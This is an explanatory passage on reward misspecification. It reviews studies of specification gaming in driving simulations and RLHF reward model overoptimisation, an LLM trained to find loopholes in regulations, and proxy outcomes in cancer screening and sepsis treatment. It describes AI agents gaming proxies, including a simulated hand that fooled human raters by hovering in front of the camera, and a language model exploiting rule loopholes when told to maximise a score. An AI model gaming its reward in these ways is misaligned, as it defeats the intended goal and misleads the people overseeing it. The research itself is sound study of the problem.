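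A game displays its score and a program can easily read the height of a surface, so both were convenient rewards. Whether the red block is on top of the blue block is harder to measure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description would also require the red block's top to be above its underside, and its underside to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer who pictures a block being stacked will easily forget to specify that it should be the right way up.

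Designers can avoid writing out such conditions by asking people to judge the result, but people can only judge what they see. In another of their cases, a simulated hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object.

### The catalogue of specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of examples of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. She started it in April 2018 with 30 examples, mostly from earlier lists by other people. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and she decides whether it fits the definition. A result that is only surprising doesn't qualify. The list had around 60 examples by April 2020, and AI Impacts' undated *Interview with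 Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* gives the number as over 70.

Deciding what belongs on the list takes some judgement. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, surprised human experts and helped to win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. We call the flipped block a failure because we know what the designers wanted.

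In the interview, Krakovna calls the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing these cases and examples from human systems. It is strong evidence that the problem occurs in very different settings. It is hard to believe that designers would have foreseen all 70 loopholes, even if each one looks easy to close once somebody has pointed it out.

The list can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many reward functions it was drawn from. Seventy failures would be 7% of 1,000 reward functions but 0.07% of 100,000. The way cases are selected also biases the list in both directions. People submit failures such as a boat that drives in circles while on fire, but not rewards that worked, and they can't submit failures that nobody noticed, such as an agent that performs slightly worse than it should because of a badly chosen bonus.

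### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

To estimate how often reward functions are faulty, researchers have to choose which ones to examine before they know which are faulty. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail, usually by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward function and the accompanying settings.

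"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight sanity checks for finding flaws in a reward function, most of which a designer can apply without training an agent. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten published reward functions reviewed in the paper allowed this comparison. Everybody would presumably prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

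One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that other researchers often use. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It takes away 2 points if the car leaves its lane completely and 0.00002 if the car is a total wreck. On a trip of 1 km at 60 km/h, a crash halfway returns

$$500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501,$$

while staying parked returns 0. By this reward, one metre of progress makes up for wrecking 50,000 cars.

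The same reward gives 1,003 points for completing the trip, so an agent that can drive safely still has good reason to. The flaw matters for an agent that can't drive safely, because the reward favours setting off even when a crash is certain.

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash risk at which driving would score the same as staying parked. One of the two, by Isele and colleagues, is for a car crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for reaching the other side and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 every fifth of a second.

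| What the car does | Time | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 4 seconds | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Stays parked until time runs out | 20 seconds | −1 |
| Crashes halfway across | 2 seconds | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |

If the car crosses safely with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$. That is about five safe crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is roughly 20 metres long, the reward treats one collision every 110 metres as no worse than leaving the car where it is.

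This result is sensitive to the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the driver's view is blocked. A car that stays parked then loses 3 points instead of 1, and compared with that, two safe crossings more than make up for a crash. The car can therefore crash more often at the intersections where it sees less and still score better than if it stayed parked.

Knox and colleagues compared all nine reward functions with American accident figures. Even the strictest allows a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, which they say shouldn't be judged by real-world standards. The comparison is also a little unfair to the intersection reward, because intersections are among the more dangerous parts of any trip, but that reward still allows a crash in every sixth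 crossing, which nobody would accept.

Under the intersection reward, each safe crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked. A stricter reward that demanded 2,000 km between collisions, about the level of the drunk teenager, would have to make one crash cancel the gain from 100,000 safe crossings. That would raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

One argument for keeping the crash penalty small is that a beginner crashes often, so a large penalty might teach it never to move, and it would then never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually as the agent improves. Raising it gradually seems right to me only if the penalty eventually reaches its full size, but a temporarily small penalty is at least easier to defend than a permanent one.

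### Progress in place of the result

Arriving safely is a single event at the end of a drive, and an untrained agent may never reach it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this. The reward functions in those 13 encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight ahead.

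These are usually signs of good driving, but there are exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In one racing project, the designers reported that their cars didn't take the best line around the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

Knox and colleagues closely studied ten publications, including eight of the 13. None of these eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether shaping changed which policy was best. Methods that guarantee the best policy stays the same, such as the one Ng and colleagues published in 1999, were about two decades old by then.

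Even a direct measure of progress can miss the point. Suppose a taxi's reward is the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would rather use the one that cancels, since a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never set out. (The one-bed clinic, where a credit for treatment leads to endless treatment, is a more extreme version of this mistake.)

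### Thirty people write a reward for the same task

In published work, it is often unclear what the true reward should be. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, avoided this problem by giving 30 people a small task with a known goal. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had some experience with reinforcement learning. Most were students, including 17 doctoral students and 7 advanced undergraduates.

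The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps to eat as often as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

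A simple reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added some kind of shaping.

To test the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for each one and counted how often the agent ate. They compared this count with the count under the optimal policy for the simple reward, using every possible placement of food and water. When food and water were in neighbouring corners and close together, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners and as far apart as possible, only 14 did. So 16 of the 30 participants, or 53%, had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

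One participant's reward function gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. When the food is far from the water, the agent earns the most reward by staying at the water and going hungry, even though these values look sensible.

A rough calculation shows why. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so an agent that stays by the water earns 0.5 for about ten steps, then −0.05 for one thirsty step before it drinks again. That comes to about 0.45 a step. Now suppose it goes to look for food and turns back as soon as it gets thirsty:

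| Distance to food | Average meals per drink | Extra reward from meals | Thirsty steps back | Reward lost on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 7.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 steps | 3.9 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

Each meal adds 0.5 reward, and each thirsty step on the way back loses about 0.5 compared with staying at the water. The trip is therefore worth making at a distance of three steps but not nine. Under the true goal, being hungry beside the water earns nothing, so going for food is better at either distance.

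Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and this reward function appears to follow the same approach. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time, and this accumulation is why an agent can collect a high total reward by waiting at the water.

Limited testing probably contributed too. The program put food and water in new random corners for each training run, and participants had to train at least three agents. Eight of the twelve possible placements put food and water in neighbouring corners, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing the harder arrangement, in which they are in opposite corners. Most participants would therefore have seen it at least once, so chance placement can't explain all the failures. Participants may have blamed the algorithm when the agent did badly in that arrangement.

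The 53% does not apply to professional work, because an engineer with several weeks would test more cases than a student with an hour. But the participants had advantages that engineers often lack. The instructions stated the goal precisely, and the program plotted how often each agent ate, so participants could compare their reward with the true one during training.

### Tuning the reward until it works

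Designers usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and then adjust the reward. All eight groups of self-driving researchers who described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two universities, and 22 of them did too.

This process catches obvious failures. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the self-driving publications, and they suspect that the designers noticed any such loopholes and changed the reward. But a reward that works with one algorithm may not work with another.

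Booth and colleagues tested this on the food-and-water task with 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one, changed a single setting and trained again. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking of the reward functions was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Leaving ties aside, if one reward function had beaten another before the change, it had about a 53% or 54% chance of beating it afterwards.

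They found a similar problem in the rewards that people wrote. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest arrangement, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that led an agent to eat about 28 times per episode, and submitted one that led an agent trained with the same algorithm to eat about once every five episodes.

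The figure of 15 out of 22 overstates how careless the participants were. They only had to make one algorithm work, not find a reward that suited all three. A reward can also describe the goal correctly and still be hard for some algorithms to learn from, which isn't outer misalignment.

The more serious risk is that an agent trained more heavily later finds a loophole in the reward function that never came up during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which would give it more time to discover behaviour that nobody has checked.

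In the same survey, seven of the 24 practitioners said that they had seen an agent exploit a loophole in their most recent reward function and had changed the function to remove it. The small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often designers run into loopholes, and the count leaves out any that nobody noticed. Eighteen practitioners had judged their rewards by watching trained agents, but only two had scored example trajectories by hand, which is how Knox and colleagues discovered that seven reward functions gave a car a higher score for crashing than for staying parked.

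## Controlled experiments in which the true reward is known

Designers who judge a reward by watching the agent have no second score to compare the reward with. In a controlled experiment, researchers write two rewards for the same task, a true reward and a proxy with a known flaw. They train the agent only on the proxy but score its behaviour with both. They can repeat this with larger networks or longer training and plot the two scores to see where they diverge.

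The food-and-water study also had a known true reward, the number of meals, but it tested how well people write rewards. The experiments below mostly keep the rewards fixed and change how strongly the agent optimises them.

### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations: self-driving cars among human drivers, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the video game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of error. Some include the right factors but weight them wrongly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Others measure the wrong concept, such as average speed when the goal is a short commute. The rest have the wrong scope. A city that monitors speed only on its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets.

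Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of the neural network, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size.

| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Sudden change |
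|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to show which kind of error is worst. The number that do harm also depends on how one varies capability. One *Riverraid* proxy, with too small a penalty for jerky movement, was one of the four that did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. When they gave the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration, and the COVID agent more test results, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward dropped, though only slightly for COVID.

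The clearest sudden change came in a task where cars merge onto a highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there.

An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and all have 3 km to go. If the car on the ramp merges, everyone drives at 25 metres per second and arrives in 120 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second, so the average speed over all 20 cars rises from 25 to 28.5. The car on the ramp then never arrives, but even if we count its trip as an hour, the average commute rises from 120 to 275 seconds.

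A developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of this. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends from weaker agents isn't enough to show that stronger ones are safe.

They also checked whether the proxies were simply bad ones. They measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of an agent from early in training and 30 from the point where its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell, which is consistent with the theorem on correlated proxies. It was negative only for the merging task with average speed as the proxy, so in that case a designer could have spotted the problem from the data.

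A flawed reward did no harm in another *Riverraid* case. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints, so their game scores went up too. (Some agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

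### The epidemic, step by step

The COVID simulation uses data from Austin, Texas to model a population. Each day, the simulator spreads the infection and reports test results to the agent, which never sees the true number of infections. The agent then raises, lowers or keeps the current restriction level, on a scale of five levels. The level affects how people behave, and therefore how fast the infection spreads.

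The proxy subtracts penalties for infections and restrictions. The true reward also subtracts a political penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a later version of the task, in which infections have a weight of 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and abrupt changes 0.01. The political term, which the proxy omits, also has a weight of 10.

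The smaller network waits until intensive care units begin to fill before it tightens the rules. The larger network tightens them much sooner, which keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. By the proxy, it is clearly better. But it restricts people when they can see few signs of an epidemic, and the true reward treats this as politically costly. With invented costs, the two policies might compare like this:

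| Policy | Infections | Restrictions | Political cost | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten late | 60 | 40 | 5 | −100 | −105 |
| Tighten early | 20 | 30 | 80 | −50 | −130 |

Many public-health officials would say that the larger network had found the better policy. If we halve the weight of the political cost, tightening early also earns the higher true reward, at −90 compared with −102.5 for tightening late. The network behaves the same way under either weight, so whether its behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on a weight that the researchers chose.

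The insulin task has the same difficulty. The proxy reward measures the patient's risk from abnormal blood sugar, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient who can't afford much. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones did but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit for low blood sugar at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A plan that gives 12 extra units a day would have to prevent slightly more than one visit a year to pay for itself. The larger network's plan cost more overall, so it counts as a failure.

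Liu, Sun and Zheng swap these roles, using expected cost as the proxy and a measure of the patient's blood sugar as the true reward. A plan that spends more to keep the patient healthier therefore counts as a success in their paper but a failure in the other.

For this reason, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. Pan and colleagues chose both the flaws and the formulas that decide what counts as harm. Each true reward is a short formula that leaves things out. If early restrictions disrupted children's schooling and neither the proxy nor the true reward had a term for it, neither curve would show the damage. The experiments show that, for a given pair of formulas, a more capable agent can widen the gap between proxy and true reward, and can do so abruptly.

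### A reward model in place of people

For a language model, the true reward is what people actually want, and measuring it means asking them thousands of questions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, which they call the gold model. It has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The gold model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons and used them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers were really improving.

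They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, involves no further training of the language model. It writes $n$ answers to each question, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and the divergence from the starting policy is

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The best of 4 answers gives a divergence of 0.64, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 and the best of 60,000 gives 10. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score in best-of-$n$ sampling follows

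$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where the starting policy scores 0 and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$, and returns to zero at $d = a/b$.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, and all the improvement has disappeared by $d = 10$. These values of $a$ and $b$ were chosen for convenience, not measured. Reaching $d = 5$ by sampling would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers. With $b = 0.25$, the true reward peaks at only 1 standard deviation when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers. It is back to zero at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone who looked only at it would see steady progress.

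Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers, and the gold scores matched the formula's prediction. That match is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula must be wrong near $d = 0$, because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than sampling does for the same improvement, so the same $d$ doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

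### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, both follow bell curves, and their variances are 1 and 0.25. An answer that scores one point higher by the proxy is then on average $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ points better by the gold model. The developer gets less than the proxy promises, but more optimisation always helps. (The theorem on heavy-tailed errors describes a worse case, in which the gain disappears.)

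Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the proxy still scores them highly even though the extra length no longer helps. In the formula, random error lowers $a$, while failures on unfamiliar answers raise $b$.

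Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and the decrease was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given size. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the language model mattered less than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also didn't think their models were powerful enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that the curves might stop holding once models were. They used GPT-3, and language models have become far more capable since, so this warning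 applies to anyone extrapolating the curves today.

### Later versions of the experiment

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a simple picture of best-of-$n$ sampling. If gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers scores roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above average when $n$ is large. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and, in their model, tells us nothing about any others. However cleverly a developer uses the data, the improvement is therefore at most about

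$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}.$$

This ceiling rises very slowly, from 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000. It is lower if only some of the answers in the data are relevant to a given question. The divergence $D$ imposes a similar ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Once $D$ exceeds about $\ln(1+2M)$, which is 7 for the small dataset and 13 for the large one, allowing more divergence adds risk without raising the ceiling. The limit on divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

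To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted, and this rule explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. But growth with $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than their rule for that proxy when the researchers added noise to the comparisons. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which explained only 57% and 80%, but they don't establish the exact form of the growth. The researchers also only sampled and reweighted existing answers, without training a new policy.

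Other experiments suggest that developers cannot always use distance from the starting policy to decide when to stop training, because a distance that is safe for one model may be unsafe for a larger one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained language models of three sizes with a method that encourages varied answers. At similar distances, the model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely, while those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not collapse right away. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the largest model over-optimise too.

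Sources also disagree about the effect of the usual penalty on divergence. Gao and colleagues found that it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, but may require more training steps.

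*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which more accurate reward models were not necessarily better for training, although a perfectly accurate one reached a given true reward with less divergence. An accurate proxy can be poor for training if, for example, it ranks two answers correctly but scores them 5.00 and 5.01, because such a small difference hardly changes the policy under the simple learning rule described earlier. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold ratings for five sizes of reward model and does not claim that every increase in size brings an improvement.

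### How golden is the gold model?

All these curves measure the gap between a proxy reward model and a gold reward model, which only stands in for human judgment. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) predicted 75.2% of human choices correctly on data it hadn't seen, so it disagreed with about one in four. Some of those disagreements must come from people who contradict each other or themselves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its gold model by size, since it has 7 billion parameters and the proxy has 70 million. That difference makes it plausible that the proxy will miss things the gold model catches, but it doesn't show that the gold model catches what people would.

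Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their work. Labels can differ from what people want, as when people judging the simulated hand wrongly believed that it was holding the object. A gold model trained on such judgements would give the trick a high score. Two reward models may also make the same mistakes because they have similar designs. For both reasons, the real quality of the answers might start to fall before the gold score does.

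One alternative is to split a set of human comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, then optimise against one model and judge the results by the other. This avoids artificial labels, but any bias the human judges share will be present in both halves.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

A regulation is similar to a reward function. It specifies outcomes and penalties, and people can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated environments to see whether a language model would learn to do this. For 32 of them, they took real rules and removed the amendments that had closed their loopholes. Another 20 contain invented rules with planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 move those rules into fictional worlds.

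The model they trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose parameters are publicly available. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, simulated the consequences and didn't change during training. Each round went as follows:

1. The trained model reads the regulation, the scoring rule and a list of patches, which are new rules against loopholes it has already used. It then writes several plans in ordinary language. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
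2. The simulator translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the results and calculates a score. The trained model can't see the list or the rules that determine the results.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other valid plan earns 1 if its score beats the previous best and 0.5 if not, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among the plans in its group.
4. Each successful loophole leads to a new patch, and the next round begins.

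Gemini-3-flash also served as the judge. It compared the trained model's plans with the amendments that the researchers had removed to decide whether a plan used a loophole that an amendment had closed. The true reward is therefore a list of known loopholes rather than a number. The experiment can show that the model found a loophole, but not how much harm using it would do.

In the environments based on real rules, the model found on average 61% of the known loopholes, and 91% of its strategies matched at least one. The 61% covers only those 32 environments, not all 72. Liu and colleagues also gave the same number of attempts to three methods that use the model without training it:

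| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of plans | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the list of patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Before this training, the model already found more than half of the real loopholes when asked to score as highly as possible. Training added about 7 percentage points for real rules, and in the fictional worlds training did worse than a single batch of plans. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a capable model will find loopholes when it has a score to maximise more strongly than the claim that reinforcement learning creates this tendency. The model may also have read about the real loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents.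 Four other models trained in the same way found between 46% and 52%.

When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. This would be expected if the loopholes lie in behaviour that the rules don't penalise at all. The model often refused direct requests for loopholes, but it almost never refused when asked to maximise a score. When it later reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of those that training had produced.

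Liu and colleagues checked the judge on 100 pairs of plans and amendments. Two people agreed on 83 pairs, a third settled the rest, and the judge matched the final verdict on 93. Despite this good agreement, the researchers warn that the judge may give too much credit to broad plans. In one environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. The trained model suggested several tricks in one short plan, which the judge matched to nine of the ten known amendments.

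One trick is to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and get off at the layover. If the direct flight costs \$300 and the longer one \$220, skipping the last leg earns the traveller 130 points, compared with 50 for buying the direct ticket. The plan also includes taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final city. This defeats the purpose of the airline's rules, but the traveller gets to the right place for less money. The reward is misaligned with the airline's goal, though a traveller would probably find nothing wrong with it.

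## Patient records and clinical trials: death counts as targets

Cancer screening trials usually have the same target as the agent in the town of 1,000, a low number of cancer deaths. Researchers randomly assign healthy people either to be invited for screening or to receive their usual care, then count deaths for ten years or more. Cancer-specific mortality is the share of a group that dies of the cancer being screened for, and all-cause mortality is the share that dies of any cause.

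*Powering cancer screening for overall mortality* (Prasad, 2013) argues that the goal of screening is longer survival and a better quality of life. Doctors have mostly assumed that if a test reduces deaths from one cancer, and deaths from other causes don't obviously rise, it also reduces deaths overall. The competing-risks formula shows how this assumption can be wrong if complications of tests, surgery or radiation kill some of the people screened.

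### Deaths under the wrong heading

Cancer-specific mortality also depends on somebody deciding what each person died of. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* describes two ways in which this can mislead. Here is an invented trial with 10,000 people in each group:

| Cause of death | Screened | Not screened |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer itself | 40 | 50 |
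| Extra tests and treatment after screening | 8 | 0 |
| Anything else | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All deaths | 1,048 | 1,050 |

If doctors attribute the eight deaths in the second row to heart attacks and infections, screening appears to cut cancer deaths by 20%, though it has prevented only two deaths. Researchers call this slippery linkage, and it biases results in favour of screening.

The opposite error, sticky diagnosis, makes screening look worse than it is. Screening finds more cancers, so more people in the screened group have a cancer diagnosis when they die of something else, and a doctor may record the cancer as the cause of death. If that happened to 12 of the 1,000 people in the third row, the screened group would have 52 recorded cancer deaths and the test would look harmful.

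Trials can reduce both errors by asking a panel of experts to review the medical notes without knowing which group each person was in. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death*, which draws on a trial of prostate screening, explains that mistakes equally common in both groups will, at worst, make screening look slightly less effective. Mistakes that are more common in one group can bias the result in either direction. But a panel can't correct a record that doesn't show any link between a test and a later death.

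### Counting every death

Black, Haggstrom and Welch (2002), in *All-Cause Mortality in Randomized Trials of Cancer Screening*, compared the two measures in 12 trials. In five of them, the measures pointed in opposite directions. In four of those five, the screened group had fewer deaths from the target cancer but at least as many deaths overall. (Both trials of chest X-rays showed higher all-cause mortality after screening, according to *Lack of benefit from low dose computed tomography in screening*.)

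*Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* (Bretthauer et al., 2023) combined 18 trials of six tests, with 2.1 million participants, and used all-cause mortality to estimate how much longer people lived because of each test. Only sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, had a statistically significant effect, with a gain of 110 days (95% confidence interval 0 to 274). The estimate for mammography was 0 days (interval from 190 days lost to 237 gained).

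They concluded that common screening tests do not save lives, with the possible exception of sigmoidoscopy. *About cancer screenings and saving lives* disputes this conclusion. The confidence interval for mammography is one reason to be cautious about it, because the data don't rule out a six-month gain in average lifespan, which would be a large benefit.

The problem is that the screened cancer causes only a small share of deaths. Suppose 11% of people die within ten years, 0.5% die of the cancer, and screening prevents a fifth of those cancer deaths without harming anyone. Cancer-specific mortality falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, and all-cause mortality from 11% to 10.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

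$$n = 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people in each group. That is about 70,000 for cancer deaths and 1.5 million for all deaths. The difference is the same 0.1 percentage points in both cases, but chance variation in all the other deaths makes it much harder to see.

*What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?* reports that in NordICC, a large trial of colonoscopy, 11.03% of the people invited for screening died within ten years, compared with 11.04% of those not invited. One would expect this result if colonoscopy did nothing, but it is also compatible with a small benefit.

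Defenders of screening also argue, as in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, that if screening reduces cancer deaths without extending life, deaths from other causes must have gone up, and researchers can look for that increase. *Is there excess mortality in women screened with mammography* reports no change in deaths from causes other than breast cancer after 13 years among women over 39. This is mildly reassuring, but those other deaths are the source of the noise in all-cause mortality, so an increase just big enough to cancel the benefit would be about as hard to detect as the benefit.

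Trial designers must therefore choose between a precise measure that can be biased and an unbiased one that is too noisy to show small effects. To judge a single screening test, cancer-specific mortality with a careful panel is a reasonable choice, because nobody designed the test to exploit errors on death certificates. The same measure would be a much worse reward for an agent that searched thousands of policies for the lowest count.

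### The AI Clinician

A reward based on deaths from any cause avoids arguments about what caused each death. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system trained with such a reward. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

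The researchers used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients into 750 states based on 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, used those counts to build a simulated patient, and calculated the best policy for it. The only reward came at the end, and it was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

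The researchers tested the AI Clinician's policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The 90-day outcome wasn't available for these patients, so they used deaths in hospital instead. The policy's estimated return was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors, and would have given less fluid. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses that the AI Clinician recommended.

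We can turn these returns into death rates. If a share $m$ of patients die and a stay lasts $T$ steps, the average return is roughly

$$100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m),$$

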